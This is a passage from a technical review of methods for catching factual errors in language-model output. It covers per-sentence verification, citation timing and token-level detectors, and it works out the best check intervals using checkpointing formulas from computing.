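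| Method | Correct names (share of list) | Correct names per answer | Wrong names per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Hiding the draft helped because a model that can see its earlier false statement tends to repeat it. Comparing the joint and two-step versions tests this fairly directly, since both use the same model and the same kind of questions. But the improvement came from deleting names, and the two-step version also lost about a third of the correct ones.

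The wording of the question also matters. For the company report, a verifier asked "What were operating costs in 2025?" has to look up the figure in the accounts. If it is asked "Were operating costs €42 million?", it sees the wrong figure and may agree with it, even if the rest of the draft is hidden.

Starting a new conversation is not enough if the verifier still sees the draft. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. Reviews in a new session, without the conversation that had produced the text, had an F1 score of 28.6 percent. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. In both cases, the model found fewer than three in ten of the inserted errors. A second review in the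 original session scored 21.7 percent, significantly lower than the new-session score.

Hiding the draft also can't remove a model's blind spots when it checks its own work. The own-answer bias in *Verification Mirage* was stronger for wrong answers than for correct ones, which suggests that the same misunderstandings affect both writing and checking, and that the bias is not just a preference for familiar text. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends outside evidence for errors that a model makes confidently and consistently. Models do seem to accept corrections once they have them. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no sign that four models resisted fixes to their own drafts when a program had confirmed the fixes.

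Newer post hoc systems therefore combine CoVe's questions with retrieved documents. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses these documents to answer a question about each claim, then scores its confidence in the answer. If the score is too low, the system retrieves more documents and tries again. It flags any claim it still can't verify and leaves the decision to the user.

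In *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, Gong and Chen (2026) test a verifier with 2 billion parameters on 2,015 finished reports by coding assistants. The verifier received each report together with source material, such as a log showing that two tests had failed. It flagged 787 of the 1,014 reports that contained an unsupported statement (78 percent) and wrongly flagged 86 of the other 1,001 (9 percent). The benchmark creates errors by editing small parts of the text, so these rates may not apply to mistakes that arise naturally.

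### EVER: validating each sentence before the next

Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, moved this kind of checking into the writing process. Their aim was to stop false statements from snowballing into later sentences. The method repeats the following steps for every sentence:

1. The model writes one sentence, with or without retrieved documents in its prompt.
2. It picks out the facts that could be wrong, such as dates, places and occupations.
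3. It turns each into a yes-or-no question that contains no pronouns, for example "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?"
4. It answers each question "true", "false" or "not enough information", either from memory or from search results.
5. If an answer is "false", it corrects the sentence using the evidence. If an answer is "not enough information", it rewrites the whole sentence.
6. It checks the new sentence. If some fact still lacks support, it marks the sentence "not sure" or, for a short question, declines to answer.

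The rule about pronouns partly solves the context problem, because each question names its subject. But unlike CoVe's open questions, these questions also contain the claimed fact, so they give the model the answer it is supposed to check.

Kang and colleagues tested EVER on biographies of 183 people. They scored the results with FActScore, which measures the percentage of a text's individual facts that are supported by reference sources. Their main post hoc baseline was RARR, which searches for evidence about a finished text and then edits the text.

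| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 36.8% | 40.3% | 71.8% |
| RARR, on the finished text | 37.8% | 41.5% | 74.3% |
| EVER, from memory | 46.7% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| EVER, with search | 76.9% | 79.5% | 94.5% |

EVER with search did much better than RARR, but the experiment doesn't show that the timing of the checks was the reason. Kang and colleagues ran RARR with the same writing models and a Google search service, so the two methods had similar access to evidence, but they also differed in how they checked and edited text. RARR is designed to preserve the original text, and its scores hardly differ from those of the unchecked drafts, while EVER rewrites every sentence that contains an unsupported fact. A fair test of timing would have applied EVER's questions and rewriting rules to finished drafts, but the team reports no such test.

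Their comparison with CoVe is even weaker. With Llama 65B, EVER scored 72.9 percent when it relied on the model's memory, and CoVe scored 71.4. But they took CoVe's score from Dhuliawala and colleagues' earlier paper, which used a Llama model to judge the facts, while they used ChatGPT to judge EVER's. The change of judge could easily account for the 1.5-point difference.

On HotpotQA's multi-article questions, EVER with retrieved evidence gave exactly the right answer 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for CRITIC, a method that uses tools to check and revise a complete answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that CRITIC did worse because it corrects the reasoning as a whole and so can't prevent snowballing. However, they took CRITIC's figure from its own paper, and CRITIC searched Google for evidence, while EVER used documents supplied with the dataset.

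Longer running time does not explain EVER's advantage. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, EVER with search took an average of 142 seconds per biography, while RARR took 211. On HotpotQA, EVER took 87 seconds and CRITIC took 84.

EVER treats missing evidence almost like evidence of an error, which can remove true statements. The team examined 300 facts with the verdict "not enough information". For 65 percent, the search results didn't mention the fact. Another 15 percent required some further inference, and 9 percent were matters of opinion. The verdict was wrong for the remaining 11 percent, because the evidence did settle the question. FActScore measures only whether the facts that remain have support, so it doesn't penalise EVER for removing a true but obscure fact.

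### Streaming-VR: the same verifier at both times

Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*. In their method, Streaming-VR, one model writes an answer, a second checks each new sentence with the earlier ones as context, and a third rewrites any sentence that fails. The third model's input includes the corrected versions of the earlier sentences.

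The verifier was Mistral 7B, a small open model, which the team trained on examples made from reference answers. GPT-4o paraphrased sentences from these answers to make true examples and added wrong information to make false ones. Only the last sentence of a training text could be false, so the verifier was not trained to judge sentences that followed an error it had missed.

The post hoc baseline, Full-VR, used the same verdicts and rewriting model, GPT-4o. If any sentence failed, Full-VR rewrote the whole answer. The table gives results for ASQA, a set of 948 ambiguous questions that need long answers, when the writing model had no documents to consult. The accuracy score measures how well the answer covers the different correct interpretations.

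| Writing model | Accuracy score: no check | Full-VR | Streaming-VR | Rewritten tokens: Full-VR | Streaming-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 114 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 117 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 100 | 62 |

Checking each sentence therefore gave the same accuracy as checking the whole answer, with less rewriting. Across all settings, it required rewriting 39.8 percent fewer tokens on ASQA and 31.5 percent fewer on QuoteSum, a second dataset whose answers combine quotations from several sources. When Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting, correcting an answer took 3.07 seconds with Streaming-VR and 5.98 seconds with Full-VR.

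Most of this saving probably comes from how much text each method rewrites. Full-VR had a verdict on each sentence but rewrote everything. A post hoc system could use such verdicts to rewrite only the faulty sentences, and it would then produce about as few tokens.

The experiment also couldn't show the main potential benefit of checking early, because the writing model never continued from a corrected sentence. The team generated complete answers in advance, split them into sentences, and passed the sentences through the verifier in order. A correction could affect later text only if a later sentence also failed and the rewriting model took the earlier correction into account. In the company report, sentences 5 and 9 would already contain 110 and 70 percent when sentence 2 was corrected.

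Ko and colleagues offer evidence that errors spread. Of the answers with at least one false sentence, 26.3 percent on ASQA and 48.9 percent on QuoteSum were false in every sentence from the first false one to the end. But an answer whose only error is in its last sentence also counts, so the percentages don't measure how often one error caused another.

Rewriting can make answers worse. GPT-4o's answers scored 34.8 without any check, but about 29.5 after GPT-4o rewrote the parts that the small verifier had rejected. All three writing models ended up close to this score, so the quality of the final answer depended mainly on the rewriting model and its instructions. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote, judged and rewrote its own answers, its score fell slightly, from 23.7 to 23.3.

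### Citations added during or after writing

A model can cite sources as it writes, or a separate step can add citations to a finished text. Neither verifies the claims by itself, because a citation identifies a source without establishing that it supports the claim. Sentence 2 of the company report could cite the correct page of the accounts and still give the wrong figure, €42 million. A system has to compare the sentence with the cited page to verify it.

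Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, using four datasets and mostly Llama 3.1 8B. They measured coverage, which is the share of the expected citations that appear in the answer, and correctness, which combines how many of the answer's citations are right with how many of the right citations it includes. The table gives the results they highlight.

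| Dataset | Coverage: during | Coverage: after | Correctness: during | Correctness: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (questions answered from documents) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact verification) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Adding citations after writing gave better coverage on every dataset than adding them during writing. Two librarians also judged samples of the results. They found that sources properly supported every claim in 78 percent of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69 percent of answers with citations added during writing. Invented or irrelevant citations were common in both, appearing in 37 and 41 percent of answers.

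These averages compare groups of methods that differ in more than timing. On FEVER, for instance, the later methods attached a citation to a fixed statement, while the others also had to generate the statement. The FEVER figures are also hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If coverage is the same as recall, as their definitions suggest, coverage of 27 percent would limit correctness to 43 percent, but they report 94 percent.

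Their clearest finding is that access to good documents mattered more than timing. On FEVER, retrieval raised the correctness of citations written during generation from 27 to 77 percent. Few other papers compare the two timings. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a 2025 survey, classifies only 4 percent of the approaches that use outside evidence as retrieving it during generation, compared with 18 percent afterwards and 58 percent before the model starts. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), citing during generation needs only one pass but relies on the model to follow the required format, while citing afterwards works with models that have no special training but needs a second stage.

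### Detectors that score every token

Token-level detectors use signals available while the model writes to estimate whether the current word is likely to be false. This avoids the slow work of extracting claims and searching for evidence. Obeso and colleagues' classifier targets invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because they have clear boundaries, whereas a claim often becomes clear only at the end of a sentence.

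Obeso and colleagues measured their detectors with AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item. On long texts by Llama 3.3 70B, the best detector reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a baseline that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The best detectors require small changes to the language model. A simpler version leaves the model unchanged, but at a 10 percent false alarm rate it caught 6 to 10 percentage points fewer of the invented entities in long texts.

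The 10 percent false alarm rate is uncertain because another language model with web search labelled the test data. When the team tested this labelling on text with known errors, it found 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. Even if the 10 percent rate is accurate, a text with 20 correct names and dates would have two false flags on average.

The detector also does not target false relations between real things, such as a true date attached to the wrong event, or statements that contradict a document the user supplied, such as the digit swap in the company report. A high score on "42" would be useful, but the number would need to be looked up even if the score were low.

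Internal activations may add less information than such comparisons suggest. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from information in the output, then added the model's internal states. AUC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Their tasks differ from Obeso and colleagues' long texts, so the results don't contradict each other. But when a detector that uses activations beats a simple baseline by a wide margin, that is weak evidence that a developer needs access to the model's internals.

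A detector can also have a good AUC and still react late. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured the delay between the first false token and the alarm. The detectors used 33 signals per token, including text statistics and the model's own probabilities. The fastest one keeps a running total of the evidence of hallucination, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold.

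Statistical theory sets a limit on how fast any such detector can be. If γ is the average number of correct tokens between false alarms, and D is the average evidence that each false token provides, then for large γ

$$\text{average delay} \ge \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

Itkin estimated D at 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, the minimum delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. On 2,700 responses, 943 of which contained false statements, the fastest detector had a delay of 11.5 tokens. That is about the average length of a false passage in the data, so the alarm typically came around the time the passage ended. An interleaved system could still use such an alarm to correct the error before the model builds on it, but a reader watching the text appear would already have seen it.

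The 11.5-token delay is also an average over only the errors that the detector caught, which were 24 percent of the total. A detector with a delay of 17.9 tokens caught 40 percent. When Itkin counted each missed error as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false alarm rate of one per 100 tokens is also less strict than it sounds, because the responses averaged about 120 tokens. If false alarms were independent, about 70 percent of entirely correct responses would trigger at least one.

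*The Detectability Gap* (2026) instead limits false alarms over the whole generation. Its detector checks a diffusion language model at 31 points while the model fills in an answer. With false alarms on at most 30 percent of correct answers, it caught 66 to 88 percent of hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset. Half of these detections came within the first 8 to 28 of the 128 generation steps.

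The table puts these results beside Gong and Chen's check of finished reports. The rates use different units, so they don't rank the detectors.

| Detector | When it checks | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, best version | At every token | 68–72% of invented entities in long texts | 10% of genuine entities |
| Itkin, fastest version | At every token | 24% of first errors | One per 100 correct tokens |
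| *The Detectability Gap* | At 31 points during generation | 66–88% of hallucinated answers | At most 30% of correct answers |
| Gong and Chen | On the finished report, with evidence | 78% of reports with an unsupported statement | 9% of sound reports |

A developer can't simply adopt a published threshold. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), the type of detector with the best AUC lost much of its accuracy with one language model because its threshold did not suit other datasets. Another detector's F1 fell to zero on one dataset, though its scores were still informative.

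Trained detectors can compete with much slower verifiers. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on mathematics, which writes out no reasoning, found errors better than GPT-4.1 and about as well as the reasoning model o4-mini. It also worked on problems in science and finance. A developer could use such a detector to choose which sentences to look up while the model writes, then judge those sentences by the evidence retrieved. This would reduce the number of searches, but any error the detector gave a low score would go unchecked until the draft was finished.

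## How often to check

EVER and Streaming-VR check after every sentence, mainly because sentences are convenient to check. A developer could instead check after every paragraph or every few words. Checking more often uses more computation but leaves less text to discard when a check fails. Engineers face the same tradeoff when they decide how often to save the progress of a long computation, and they have had a formula for it since 1974.

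### Failures that stop a program

A hardware failure can interrupt a simulation that has been running for days. To avoid starting again from the beginning, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of its current state, and after a failure it restarts from the latest one. Suppose that saving takes time C, that failures occur at an average rate λ, and that the program works for a time T between checkpoints. Saving then adds C/T to the running time. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 of work, so failures add λT/2. The total overhead is approximately

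$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda}}$$

Young derived this result in 1974 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* and applied it to an IBM computer that failed about once every 15 hours of running time. Saving a checkpoint took 15 seconds, so the best interval between checkpoints was about 21 minutes.

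Young's formula is an approximation that works when failures are rare. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, tested it in simulations where saving took five minutes. The simple model predicted running times well when failures came once a day, but poorly when they came every 15 minutes. In the latter case, Young's formula gives an interval of 12.2 minutes, and Daly's more exact version gives 9.1. Engineers now call the square-root rule the Young/Daly formula.

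### Errors that only a check can find

Young assumes that the operator notices a failure as soon as it happens. That is reasonable for a crash, but a language model doesn't stop when it writes a false figure. Computers have similar errors. For example, cosmic radiation can change a number in memory, and the program continues with the wrong value. Engineers call these silent errors because they go unnoticed until something checks for them.

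Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, adapt the formula to silent errors by placing a check before every checkpoint. The check finds an error only at the end of the segment, wherever in the segment it occurred. Each error therefore costs the whole interval T instead of half of it, and the factor of 2 disappears. Their version adds the cost of the check to the cost of saving. Saving a prefix of text costs almost nothing, so for a language model only the cost of the check, V, matters:

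$$\text{overhead} \approx \frac{V}{T} + \lambda T \qquad\qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{V}{\lambda}}$$

For example, if a model makes one error per 2,000 tokens on average and a check takes as much compute as generating 50 tokens, the best interval between checks is √(50 × 2,000), or about 316 tokens.

The total cost also has to include segments that fail more than once. If errors occur at random and at a constant rate, a segment of T tokens is correct with probability e^(−λT), so the model needs an average of e^(λT) attempts to get it right. Each attempt costs T + V. An output of L tokens therefore costs

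$$\frac{L}{T}\,(T+V)\,e^{\lambda T}$$

With 13 segments of about 308 tokens each, the expected total is about 5,400 tokens. The finished text accounts for 4,000 of these, discarded text for about 665 and checks for about 760. If the verifier checks only the whole output, the model starts again after every failed check. Only 13.5 percent of these drafts are correct, so the model needs 7.4 drafts on average, and the expected total rises to about 29,900 tokens.

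The table gives the expected cost in tokens for different intervals, at this error rate and at a much lower one.

| Segments | Tokens per segment | One error per 2,000 tokens | One error per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 29,926 | 4,215 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 11,145 | 4,183 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6,925 | 4,242 |
| 8 | 500 | 5,650 | 4,422 |
| 13 | 308 | 5,423 | 4,664 |
| 25 | 160 | 5,687 | 5,258 |
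| 40 | 100 | 6,308 | 6,006 |

At the higher error rate, any interval between 160 and 500 tokens keeps computation within 5 percent of the minimum, so a developer needs only a rough estimate of the error rate. The best interval depends on the square root of the error rate, so a fourfold error in the estimate changes the interval by a factor of two.

At one error per 100,000 tokens, the formula gives an interval of 2,236 tokens, which in practice means dividing the output into two segments. Two segments use about 4,180 tokens of computation, less than 1 percent below the 4,215 for a single check at the end. Thirteen segments would use 11 percent more than the single check. If errors are rarer than about one per 163,000 tokens, checking only at the end uses the least computation. Early checks therefore save less computation as models improve, unless outputs become longer at the same pace.

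The figure of 29,900 tokens assumes that the system discards whole drafts. Rewriting only the wrong passages would take far fewer tokens. During generation, if the verifier can identify the faulty step, as Elimelech and colleagues' equation test does, the model can likewise keep the correct beginning of the segment. An error then wastes half a segment on average, which brings back the factor of 2 and raises the best interval to 447 tokens.

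Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the exact best interval for a system that repeats each rejected segment:

$$k^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{V^2 + \frac{4V}{\beta}} - V\right), \qquad \beta = -\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here k* is the number of steps between checks and ε is the probability of an error at each step. In the 4,000-token example, this gives 292 tokens between checks instead of 316, which changes the cost by only about 0.1 percent.

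They tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations on very large numbers, each using the previous result. The model made an error in 4.9 percent of steps, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. In the checked runs, a program examined the result after every k steps, and if the check failed, the model went back to the last verified result. The team counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The formula correctly predicted which of the intervals they tried would use the least computation, which was 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively. When a check counted as one call, the formula predicted that checking every four steps would take computation equal to 24.4 calls, and the measured average was 24.2. This is good evidence for the formula when the verifier is perfect, but few language tasks have a perfect verifier.

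The same tradeoff applies when a person does the checking. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model to decide when an AI agent should pause and ask its user to confirm its work. In a study with 48 participants, tasks took 13.54 percent less time with these pauses than with a single confirmation at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred the pauses. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), running automated checks every five steps instead of only at the end slightly raised an agent's success rate on computer tasks, from 24.9 to 26.5 percent.

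### Checkpoints that already contain the error

Returning to a checkpoint helps only if the error came after it. Some errors become visible long after they occur, and by then the system may have saved them in one or more checkpoints.

Suppose that sentence 8 of the company report also gives the correct operating profit, €36 million. A verifier with no access to the accounts checks after every third sentence whether the figures agree. The checks after sentences 3 and 6 pass because nothing yet contradicts costs of €42 million. The check after sentence 9 fails because revenue of €60 million minus costs of €42 million leaves a profit of €18 million, not €36 million. The system then returns to its latest checkpoint, the end of sentence 6, but the text up to that point still contains the wrong cost. The model might change the profit to €18 million, and the next check would pass with two wrong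 figures in the report.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, analyse the remedy of keeping several checkpoints and returning to one from before the error. They first assume that the system can store every checkpoint and knows when the error occurred. A delay in detecting errors then doesn't change the best interval between checkpoints, because it increases the time lost to each error by the same amount whatever the interval.

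If a computer has room for only a few checkpoints, all of them may contain an error by the time it is detected, and the job then has to start again. Aupy and colleagues calculate this risk for a ten-day job on a machine that keeps three checkpoints. An error occurs every 8.8 hours on average and takes about 17.5 minutes to detect. If saving takes ten minutes, the best interval is about 100 minutes, and the risk of losing all three checkpoints during the job is 1 in 2,617. If saving takes only one minute, the best interval falls below 35 minutes and the risk rises to 1 in 2, because the three checkpoints cover a much shorter period and an error is more likely to be older than all of them. Reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 requires an interval of about 111 minutes, which raises the share of time lost from about 10 percent to 15 percent.

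*Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) lists three drawbacks of keeping several checkpoints: they take up a lot of storage, they may all contain the error, and it may be unclear which of them are clean. The first is a minor problem for text, since a saved prefix can be a few kilobytes. A system can therefore keep a prefix for every sentence instead of spacing a few checkpoints far apart to cover a long delay in detecting an error. The second is also less serious, because the user's request is always a clean starting point. But finding the last clean prefix is as hard for text as for a simulation. The models tested in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* often failed to identify the step where a long task went wrong.

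A system can avoid this search if it knows the longest time an error can stay hidden. In *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) assume that a check always finds an error once D steps have passed, counting the step in which it occurred. In their simplest scheme, each segment has D − 1 steps and the system keeps two checkpoints. If the check at the end of a segment passes, the checkpoint from the start of that segment must be clean, because the check would have found any error in it. The system can then delete the older checkpoint and save a new one. If the check fails, the system returns to the older checkpoint, since the newer one may contain the error.

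Shorter segments require more checkpoints to cover the same delay. In simulations with a delay of 70 steps (D = 70) and one error per 116 steps, six checkpoints with 14-step segments worked best. The job took 2.66 times as long as it would have without errors or checks, compared with about four times as long with 70-step segments. When errors were rarer than about one per 880 steps, two checkpoints with the longest segments worked best.

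For a language model, D is often unknown. The consistency check catches the wrong cost in the report only because sentence 8 contradicts it. Without that sentence, the check would miss the error however much text followed. Looking up the cost in the accounts would reveal the error at the first check, so in this case better evidence would help more than changing the interval or adding checkpoints.

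### How real verifiers and models change the interval

The interval of 316 tokens also depends on the assumptions that every verdict is correct, each retry is independent of the last attempt, and the error rate is constant.

Missed errors can make the best interval longer or shorter, depending on whether later checks reread earlier text. Suppose the verifier has an 80 percent chance of catching each error. If it reads only the newest segment, it can't catch an error it has already missed. The model then repeats fewer segments, and the best interval rises to 354 tokens. But a third of the finished outputs contain an error, and changing the interval doesn't reduce that share. If the verifier instead rereads the whole prefix at each check, with a new 80 percent chance of catching the error, it eventually finds nearly all of them. By then the model has written more text after the error, so the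 best interval falls to 283 tokens.

A developer can also place quick, unreliable checks between thorough ones. According to the formula in Bautista-Gomez and colleagues' 2016 paper, a check that catches half of all errors and raises no false alarms is worth adding halfway between two full checks if it takes less than about a seventh of the computing time of a full check. If each check has a fixed chance of a false alarm and the system repeats only the latest segment, false alarms add the same percentage to the total computing time at any interval, but if the system goes back further, they are a reason to check less often.

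Retries are often not independent. Young noticed in 1974 that computer failures often come in groups, because operators wrongly believe they have fixed the cause. Similarly, a language model that misreads a source or misunderstands a step is likely to make the same mistake again. If a retry succeeds only one time in four, whatever the segment's length, the model generates four extra segments per error on average, and the best interval falls by half, to 158 tokens. If the model makes the same mistake every time, no interval helps, and the system has to give the model feedback or return to an earlier point.

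The error rate also varies within an output. Computer hardware often fails more at the beginning of a job, and Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note in their survey that the intervals should then become longer as the job continues. If a language model becomes less accurate as its output grows, the intervals should become shorter. When its error rate quadruples, the best interval halves. Part of the decline in accuracy that Sinha and colleagues measured came from earlier errors in the history, so the error rate may rise less in a system that removes errors as they occur.

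Errors can also be concentrated in a few difficult places, as they were in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle. An interval based on the average rate then puts too many checks in the easy parts and too few in the hard ones. Clustering can also reduce the number of segments that fail. If errors always came in pairs a few tokens apart, one retry would usually fix both, and the best interval would be 447 tokens.

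Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between calculations, yet the formula based on the average rate still predicted token use well. They also prove that the formula can give limits on token use when the error rate is uncertain. Suppose the rate always stays between one error per 4,000 tokens and one per 1,000, even after failed attempts. With a perfect verifier and 13 segments, the 4,000-token output will then take between about 5,020 and 6,330 tokens on average. These limits hold even if retries aren't independent, but they depend on a reliable upper limit on the error rate, which is hard to find for a model that repeats its mistakes.

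A check may also take longer on a longer segment. Zhao and colleagues show that if the time is proportional to the segment's length, it is best to check after every step, because many short checks take no longer than one long check of the same text. V in the formula should therefore include only the time that is the same for every check, such as the time to start a compiler.

A developer who doesn't know the error rate can adjust the interval while the system runs. The survey describes a method for supercomputers that changes the interval until the total time spent saving equals the expected time spent repeating lost work, because the two are about equal at the best interval. For a language model, the developer would compare the time spent on checks with the time spent generating text that is later discarded. The interval is probably too short if checks take more time, and too long if discarded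 text does.

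## Which points to check

Points in an output differ in ways that the formula for the best check interval ignores. Some fall in the middle of an unfinished statement, some steps go wrong more often than others, and some errors do more harm. Suppose a developer can check only four of the company report's twelve sentences. Checking sentences 1, 2, 5 and 9 would cover all four that contain figures, whereas checking every third sentence would cover only one of them.

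### When a step is ready for a check

A verifier can't check a step until it has all the information its rule requires. In interwhen, the system that Bhat and colleagues built, a verifier returns "unknown" if any value it needs is missing from the model's reasoning so far. In the company report, a program that recomputes percentages has nothing to test before sentence 5, so running it earlier would be wasted work. Suitable points are also easier to find in mathematics, where each formula can count as a step, than in reasoning about plans and puzzles, which often includes hypotheses and changes of direction that leave no obvious dividing lines.

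A trained scorer gives no such warning, because it returns a number for any fragment, finished or not. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied scorers for mathematical solutions in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. Developers usually run these scorers at every blank line. In more than half of cases, the score changed by less than 1 percent of its range over two steps. They suggest that blank lines often don't mark complete steps of reasoning, and that scoring unfinished fragments may add noise. But a stable score doesn't prove that a check was unnecessary, because nobody could have known beforehand that the score would stay the same.

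### The break-even rule

If a check always gives the right verdict, it is worth running when

$$p \times H > c$$

where p is the chance that the step is wrong, H is the harm of letting the error pass, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose an accountant charges €2 to compare one sentence with the accounts. Sentence 2 has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and publishing a wrong cost figure would cost the company €500. The expected loss is €10, so the check is worthwhile. Sentence 10, which names the source of two figures, also has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, but a wrong source would cost only €20. The expected loss is 40 cents, so the accountant should skip it.

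Factories face a similar decision about parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the "all-or-none rule" of the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Under this rule, a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one, and otherwise none. Inspecting only some parts never costs less, because every part has the same chance of being defective and the same repair cost. For text, checking only some steps makes sense because the risk of an error and the harm it would do vary from step to step. The interval formula also differs from Deming's rule because it assumes that one check can cover all the text since the last one.

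A reliable final check weakens the case for an expensive early one. Deming's rule also assumes that the factory tests every finished product, so a defective part leads to a repair but never reaches a customer. If a final check would likewise catch an error in the company report, H is only the extra cost of fixing it late. If rewriting sentences 5 and 9 costs €5, checking sentence 2 early saves 10 cents on average, far less than the accountant's fee.

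Real verifiers miss errors and raise false alarms. With a detection rate of d, a false alarm rate of f and a harm of h from each false alarm, the rule becomes

$$p\,d\,H > c + (1-p)\,f\,h$$

If the accountant catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct sentences, and each false alarm costs €20, then checking sentence 2 has an expected benefit of €8 and an expected cost of €3.96. The check is still worthwhile, but by a smaller margin.

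A check also can't remove errors that the model makes after it. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a long chain of agents in which each one checks its input, then does its own work. If e is the chance that an agent makes a new error and r is the share of incoming errors that its check removes, the share of wrong outputs settles at

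$$m = \frac{e}{e + r - er}$$

With e at 2 percent and no checks, every output is eventually wrong, because errors in this model never disappear by themselves. A check that removes half of the incoming errors reduces the share of wrong outputs to 3.9 percent, one that removes 90 percent reduces it to 2.2 percent, and a perfect one reduces it to 2 percent. A mediocre check therefore brings nearly all of the benefit. The 90 percent check is worth using only if avoiding another 1.7 wrong outputs per hundred justifies the extra resources. The model leaves out false alarms, which could change the comparison.

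Greater potential harm doesn't always make an imperfect check more useful. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that can decline to act when it is unsure whether stored information is still true. The same reasoning applies to a company that can publish its report or hold it back at a cost of €100. Suppose the report has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious error, and a verifier catches 80 percent of such errors with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. The chance of an error is then 2.4 percent if the report passes and 47 percent if it fails. If the error would do less than about €213 of harm, the company should publish even after a fail. If it would do more than €4,150 of harm, the company should hold the report back even after a pass. The check can change the decision only if the harm is between those amounts, and the cost of the check narrows that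 range. If the verifier were perfect and cost less than €90, there would be no upper limit.

### From every step to the whole solution

Chen and colleagues connected beam search and best-of-N through one parameter, g, the number of steps between scores. Their variable-granularity search scores several candidate steps and keeps the best few. It extends each of these by g − 1 steps without scoring, then generates several alternatives for the next step, scores them and repeats. They describe g = 1 as beam search and g equal to the length of the solution as best-of-N.

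The best value of g depended on the model that wrote the solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 88 percent accuracy when the scorer ran every third step. Scoring every step took about four times as much computation and reached 87.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model without special training in mathematics, did best when the scorer ran at every step. This fits the interval formula, which gives fewer checks for a lower error rate.

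Harder problems also seemed to need more frequent checks. Chen and colleagues measured how far they could raise g while keeping at least 95 percent of the accuracy they got with g = 1, and this limit fell as the problems got harder. But on problems from AIME, a harder competition, every model tended to do better with less frequent scoring when enough computation was available. The team suggests that these problems may require a wider search, or that the scorer may be less reliable on them. Difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how often to check unless the developer also knows how well the verifier scores hard problems.

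The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking less often, because g also changes how many alternatives the model writes. If the search keeps B₁ partial solutions and generates B₂ alternatives for each, then the number of steps it generates for solutions of length L is

$$B_1\,(g-1+B_2)\,\frac{L}{g}$$

With four alternatives, the search generates 4B₁L steps when g = 1 and 2B₁L when g = 3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the savings come from generating fewer steps, not from running the scorer less often.

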